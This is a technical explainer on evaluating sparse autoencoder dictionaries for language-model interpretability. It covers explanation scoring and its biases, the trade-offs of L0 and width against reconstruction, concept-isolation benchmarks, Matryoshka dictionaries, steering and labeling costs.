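- When the highlights in intruders were in random positions, a rule that looked only at those positions was right 80% of the time. Genuine passages always had a highlight in the center, and the intruder usually did not.
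- Copying the pattern of highlights from another genuine passage reduced that rule's accuracy to 20%, the same as guessing.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* also highlights random tokens in the intruder passages. It highlights as many tokens as in the genuine passages but doesn't match their arrangement. If a latent fires on several neighboring tokens, the intruder could therefore be easier to spot from the highlights alone, whatever the latent's meaning.

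Another potential problem is that frequent latents may also fire in the intruder. This happened in 5.8% of Jedryszek and Crook's trials, mostly for the densest latents. Removing those trials only lowered overall accuracy from 0.343 to 0.340, so they don't explain the judge's low accuracy.

### Scores for random autoencoders and random models

Sparsity alone does not appear to produce high scores. Paulo and colleagues tested a TopK autoencoder with random weights, and its median scores were 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, slightly above those for random descriptions.

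Sparsity alone is therefore not enough for a high score on a balanced test. But the random-latent control can't show whether high-scoring descriptions are precise. Easy negatives raise a score only when the description gets the latent's general subject right, and random latents usually have no subject.

As a different control, Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia-1B with its final weights and with random ones. Dictionaries for the trained model generally scored significantly higher on SAEBench's tests, except on the test of whether removing the latents for one category leaves classifiers for other categories unaffected. They advise caution about this comparison because SAEBench is mainly meant for comparing dictionaries on the same model. Still, the result suggests that SAEBench scores depend both on what the language model has learned and on how the autoencoder divides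 up its activations.

### Which trends could the scoring produce by itself?

The rise in detection scores with width could come entirely from the scoring method. Easy negatives could produce a rise as large as the one on Gemma 2 9B, and SAEBench's changing mix of passages could add to it. The rise in fuzzing scores and the results for token patterns suggest latents in wider dictionaries really are somewhat easier to describe, but nobody has shown this with written descriptions and hard negatives.

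Some of the effect of L0 on Gemma 2 2B scores could also come from the scoring method. The mix of passages is unlikely to cause the whole trend, because scores for comparable Pythia-160M dictionaries hardly changed with L0. Easy negatives are harder to rule out, because they would raise scores on Gemma but not on Pythia if only the Gemma descriptions usually got the general subject right. The Pythia scores, between 0.713 and 0.733, are close to what a scorer would get for a rare latent by always answering "no", so those descriptions may have conveyed very little.

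A bias toward rare latents can't explain why L0 seems to affect scores independently of firing frequency. On Gemma 2 2B, wider dictionaries with twice the L0 scored lower even though their average latent fired half as often. If the test favors rare latents at these frequencies, it should have raised the wider dictionaries' scores, so correcting for the bias would make the difference larger.

Within a single dictionary, easy negatives could make detection scores fall as firing frequency rises, because broad descriptions lose more points for latents that fire often. But easy negatives are probably not the only reason dense latents score badly. Dense latents also do poorly on fuzzing, where easy negatives should matter about equally at most frequencies, and researchers who inspected dense latents directly often found no clear pattern.

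## What is lost when a dictionary is chosen for easy explanations?

Lowering L0 and widening a dictionary both tend to raise explanation scores. However, lowering L0 makes reconstructions worse if the width stays the same. A wider dictionary usually improves reconstruction at a fixed L0, but it requires more computation and labeling, and in most designs it makes individual concepts harder to isolate.

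### How much reconstruction a lower L0 costs

Gao and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries of many sizes on GPT-4's activations and fitted a formula to the reconstruction error that remained once training had converged:

$$E(n,k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-0.017}\,e^{-0.042\,\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

Here $n$ is the number of latents, $k$ is the number active on each token, and $E$ is the squared error divided by the error from always predicting the average activation. An $E$ of 0.4 means that the reconstruction misses 40% of the variation in the activations. The formula gives these values:

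| Active latents | n = 16,384 | n = 131,072 | n = 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 32 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| k = 128 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

Reducing $k$ from 128 to 32 adds about 0.08 to the error at each width, and multiplying the width by eight removes between 0.06 and 0.09. A dictionary of 131,072 latents with 32 active therefore reconstructs GPT-4's activations about as well as one of 16,384 latents with 128 active. Width can't make up for every reduction in $k$, because the last term of the formula doesn't contain $n$. With 32 active latents, that term leaves an error of 0.20 however wide the dictionary is.

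On Gemma 2 2B, detection scores rose by about 0.035 for each halving of L0, so the same fourfold reduction might raise them by 0.07. Together, these results suggest that each gain of 0.01 on detection loses a little over one percentage point of the variation in the activations. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different language models.

SAEBench measures the effect on the language model's predictions instead. Karvonen and colleagues found that loss recovered improved with L0 and generally improved with width in all seven designs. It also rose consistently with width in the Gemma Scope dictionaries, up to a million latents. The training method mattered most when L0 was low. Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK recovered the most loss and ReLU the least. Between 100 and 500, most designs did about equally well. A better training method can therefore partly make up for a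 low L0.

Extra width does not always help. Among He and colleagues' dictionaries for the attention outputs of Qwen3-1.7B, the wider ones preserved the model's predictions less reliably. Smith and colleagues' penalty on dense latents also made reconstruction slightly worse.

Some of the improvement in reconstruction with width would happen even if the extra latents meant nothing. Picking one latent out of 16,384 takes 14 bits, and picking one out of 131,072 takes 17. With 32 active latents, the choice of latents in the wider dictionary can therefore convey up to 96 more bits about the activation. For this reason, Gao and colleagues consider it unfair to compare reconstruction errors across widths. In the extreme case, an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one meaningless latent active at a time.

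### Replacing latents with their descriptions

An explanation score does not measure how much of the activation a latent reconstructs, and reconstruction error does not measure whether anyone can describe the latents. Gao and colleagues captured both when they ran GPT-2 small on activations rebuilt from the latents' token patterns. Before decoding, they multiplied each latent's predicted value $s$ by the constant $c$ that brings it closest to the true value $a$. This constant minimizes the average squared error $E[(a - cs)^2]$, and setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives

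$$c = \frac{E[sa]}{E[s^2]}$$

Suppose that a latent always fires with a strength of 1 and that its description predicts either 1 or 0. If the description has precision $P$ and recall $R$, then $c = P$, and the predictions account for a share $PR$ of the latent's average squared value. The description "the word stop" is too broad for the latent that fires on a fifth of all uses of "stop". The description has perfect recall but a precision of 0.2, so it accounts for only a fifth of the latent's average squared value. The same description would score almost 1 on a balanced detection test with random negatives.

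The test also weights latents in proportion to how often they fire. Suppose the decoder directions are orthogonal and have length 1. A latent that fires on a share $f_i$ of tokens with strength $m_i$ adds $f_i m_i^2(1 - P_iR_i)$ to the error in the decoded vector. A poorly described latent that fires on 10% of tokens therefore adds 100 times as much error as an equally strong, equally poorly described one that fires on 0.1%. Easy descriptions of rare latents can't offset poor descriptions of dense ones the way they can in an ordinary average.

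Wide, sparse dictionaries did best on this test, even though they reconstruct less accurately at a low L0. The token patterns also preserved more of GPT-2's performance than explanations based only on pairs of neighboring tokens. Written descriptions could give a different result.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, ran a version of the test with written descriptions. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active at a time, to replace one feed-forward block of Pythia-160M. They then gave Llama 3 8B each latent's description and a text, and had it predict on a scale from 0 to 10 how strongly the latent would fire on the text's last token.

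With the transcoder's true values, Pythia predicted text about as well as a version of itself trained on only 25% of the data. When all the values came from the descriptions, it did about as well as a version trained on 10% to 15%. Setting the block's output to zero had about the same effect. A sparse autoencoder in the same layer gave similar results.

The main problem was false positives. The descriptions were right about inactive latents only around 80% of the time. With more than 32,700 inactive latents on each token, that means about 6,500 false activations alongside 32 real ones. An accuracy of 99% would still produce about 330, and keeping the number below 32 would take 99.9%. A detection score that looks excellent can therefore be far too low for rebuilding the model's activations. For example, a description that was right about 99% of inactive passages and 90% of active ones would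 score 0.945 on a balanced detection test.

Paulo and Belrose reduced the false positives by adjusting each latent's predictions to match the distribution of its true values, but this also removed some correct activations. Without the adjustment, the rewritten Pythia performed as if it had barely been trained. When they based the adjustment on the actual distribution of the predictions being tested, it did better than a model with the block set to zero.

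Detection scores were still informative, since replacing the highest-scoring latents did less damage than replacing random ones. But the experiment used only one width and one L0, so it can't show whether wide, sparse dictionaries would also do best with written descriptions. Repeating it for many dictionaries would take a lot of computation, because 10,000 prompts and 32,768 latents require 327 million predictions.

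A newer method from Anthropic reconstructs activations from text, without a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variance, which corresponds to an error of 0.2 to 0.4 on the scale Gao and colleagues used, although the language models and layers were different.

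Descriptions could be false even when the reconstruction was accurate. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. The training rewards any wording that helps the second model rebuild the activation, whether or not it is true. The method also describes one activation at a time, so it has no reusable latents to count or switch off. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the English description replaces the learned dictionary, whereas a sparse autoencoder's latents get their labels after training.

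### How well latents isolate a concept

Some uses of a dictionary require changing one concept without disturbing others. SAEBench includes three tests of this:

- RAVEL changes one fact about something and checks that related facts stay the same. For example, the model should place Paris in Japan but still give its language as French.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) sets the latents most relevant to one category to zero, such as dentists in a collection of biographies. It then compares the damage to that category's classifier with the damage to classifiers for other categories.
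- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has seen only male professors and female nurses, so it confuses gender with profession. The test removes the latents most relevant to gender and measures how much better the classifier then recognizes professions.

The SCR score is the share of the possible improvement that removing the latents achieves. If removing them raises accuracy from 60% to 75%, and a classifier trained directly on the professions reaches 90%, the score is 0.5.

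RAVEL and TPP scores were highest at L0 values above 400, where explanation scores are lower, and the effect was especially strong for TPP. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a low L0 forces several concepts into one latent, which makes them harder to change separately. This fits the mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in synthetic data. But the mixing explanation is incomplete, because SCR tests a very similar ability and its scores were usually highest at L0 values between 20 and 200.

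Width caused problems more consistently. In most designs, SCR scores fell and absorption worsened as the dictionary widened. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries, TPP scores fell too. SCR scores may have fallen because the test removes a fixed number of latents, usually 20. If a narrow dictionary uses 20 latents for gender and a wider one divides the same information among 80, removing 20 from the wider one would leave most of that information in place.

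To test this, Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of removed latents from 5 to 500. Most designs without nesting still did worse at 65,000 latents than at 16,000, so removing a fixed number of latents can't fully explain the drop. ReLU dictionaries improved with width, but they started with the lowest scores.

Results from the December 2024 version of the benchmark were less clear. When Karvonen and colleagues removed only a few latents, narrow dictionaries had an advantage, but when they could remove up to 500, they saw no clear difference between widths. Removing only a few is more realistic if a person has to inspect each latent first.

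### How Matryoshka dictionaries keep general latents

Matryoshka dictionaries are the main exception to these problems with width. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named the design after Russian nesting dolls, because each smaller dictionary sits inside the next. If the nested sizes are 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000, the first 1,000 latents have to reconstruct the activations alone, then the first 4,000, and then all 16,000. Apart from a term that helps prevent dead latents, the training loss is the sum of the errors at every size:

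$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \{m_1,\ldots,m_r\}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. The earliest latents appear in every term, which is why they have to be general, while later ones can specialize.

The earlier example of 10 dogs, 10 cats and 20 other animals shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest nested dictionary contains only the animal latent. If that latent fires on every animal, the smallest dictionary misses only what is specific to dogs and cats, for a total squared error of 20. If the dog and cat latents absorb their share of the animal direction, the animal latent stops firing on those 20 words and the error rises to 40. The full dictionary reconstructs everything perfectly in both cases. Absorption still uses 20 fewer activations, but a sparsity penalty would make it lower the loss only if the penalty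 per activation were greater than 1, the squared length of a whole feature.

Bussmann and colleagues tested the Matryoshka autoencoder on synthetic data similar to that of Chanin and colleagues. It recovered the true features with only small errors, while an ordinary autoencoder again showed absorption. They also found that absorption appeared as width increased in ordinary dictionaries for a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, a latent for female words fired on "Lily", but in one of 1,000, "Lily" had its own latent and the latent for female words did not fire on it.

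On Gemma 2 2B with L0 between 20 and 200, Matryoshka dictionaries had the best results on RAVEL, TPP, SCR and absorption. Their scores generally held steady or improved as width increased. They reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries and took somewhat longer to train.

They seem to lose little in explanation score. In Ghosh and colleagues' dictionaries with an L0 near 80, they scored higher than BatchTopK at 16,384 latents and slightly lower at 65,536.

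Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka dictionaries often did no better than other designs, and on Pythia-160M they had no advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such a small model represents concepts like professions too weakly for the test to work well. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee the same useful features across training runs or sparsity levels.

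### Do latents with better explanations steer better?

Steering adds a latent's direction to a model's activations to push its output toward a concept. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tested whether dictionaries with higher explanation scores were better for steering. A language model gave each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them made the steering score 0.

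Across the study's 90 dictionaries, the rank correlation between explanation and steering scores (Kendall's tau) was 0.30, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42. This means the dictionary with the higher explanation score also had the higher steering score in about 65% of pairs, where 50% would mean no relationship.

The correlation was 0.54 at an L0 of 50, 0.18 at 160, and slightly negative at 520 and 820. Each figure comes from only 15 dictionaries, so chance alone could easily produce values between about −0.37 and 0.37. Only the correlation at an L0 of 50 is clearly outside that range, and it could partly reflect differences between the three language models, because each group of 15 includes dictionaries for all of them.

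The study then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence about the next token when amplified. Average steering scores at least doubled:

| Language model | All latents | Selected latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.328 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.289 |

These gains may be somewhat too high, because the study tried several groups of latents for each dictionary and kept the one that steered best. A dictionary's explanation score did not predict its percentage gain from selecting latents (the correlation was −0.07, with an interval that included zero). Explanation scores could still be related to steering scores after selection, because a dictionary that already steered well had less room for a large percentage gain.

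### What extra width costs

Training computation grows faster than width if each dictionary trains until its error stops falling, instead of on a fixed amount of text. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to reach that point grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, where $n$ is the number of latents, so total computation grows as about $n^{1.65}$. An eightfold increase in width would then need about four times as much text and 31 times as much computation. Extra latents can also be wasted, since up to 90% of the latents in their dictionaries died when no measures were taken to prevent it. With such measures, only 7% were dead in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million latents.

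Labeling costs also grow in proportion to width. Paulo and colleagues estimated in 2024 that descriptions from Llama 3.1 70B would cost $200 per million latents. The table uses their prices to estimate the cost at three widths, with each latent scored on 100 test passages.

| Task, at 2024 prices | 16,384 latents | 131,072 latents | 1,048,576 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing descriptions, Llama 3.1 70B | $3 | $26 | $210 |
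| Detection scoring, Llama 3.1 70B | $96 | $770 | $6,200 |
| Detection scoring, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $900 | $7,200 | $58,000 |
| Simulation scoring, Llama 3.1 70B | $590 | $4,700 | $38,000 |

The estimate for writing descriptions looks low. The explainer reads 40 passages of 32 tokens for each latent, which would cost about $440 per million latents at the per-token price implied by the scoring estimates. Even so, testing the descriptions costs far more than writing them. A small embedding model could score 100,000 latents for about $50, but its scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.32, compared with 0.59 for detection.

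These costs matter mainly to someone who needs a reliable label for every latent. Comparing dictionaries is cheap at any width because a random sample of latents is enough. Detection scoring for 1,000 latents cost about $6 with Llama 3.1 70B.

### Choosing a dictionary for a task

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats a feature's interpretability, its role in the model's computation and its usefulness as separate questions. A latent can do well on one and badly on another, so the best dictionary depends on what it will be used for.

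A wide dictionary with a low L0 is a reasonable choice for exploring what a model represents, because it offers more latents with good descriptions. The false positives in Paulo and Belrose's experiment are a good reason to check a description against text that resembles the latent's contexts before relying on it.

Reconstruction matters more when the goal is to reproduce the model's computation, so researchers should avoid a very low L0 unless they can use a much wider dictionary. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, the dictionary must be roughly eight times as wide to offset a fourfold reduction in active latents.

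For removing or changing one concept, Matryoshka dictionaries have the best evidence at ordinary L0 values. With other designs, a narrower dictionary is often better if a person can inspect only a few latents. A higher L0 may also help, although the evidence for this is clearer on RAVEL and TPP than on SCR.

Explanation scores are a poor guide to how well a dictionary detects a known concept. Among the SAEBench dictionaries with 65,000 latents, ReLU dictionaries with an L0 above 200 were the best at identifying a labeled concept with a single latent, though they did worse than other designs on most of the tests. A classifier trained directly on the model's activations may do better still. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a comparison in which stronger classifiers of this kind reduced the apparent advantage of sparse autoencoders.

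For steering, choosing latents by their effect on the output seems to matter more than choosing a dictionary by its explanation score. A direction calculated from the activations, without an autoencoder, is also worth testing. In one benchmark cited by Lamsiyah and colleagues, this method scored 84.5 at controlling the language of a model's answers, compared with 42.3 for a sparse autoencoder. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the difference.

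For a dictionary used for several tasks, Karvonen and colleagues suggest a large Matryoshka dictionary with an L0 in their compromise range of 50 to 150, although this will not be the best setting for every task. The right width can also depend on the layer. In the December 2024 results for Gemma 2 2B, wider dictionaries were consistently worse at detecting labeled concepts in layer 5, but results were mixed in later layers.
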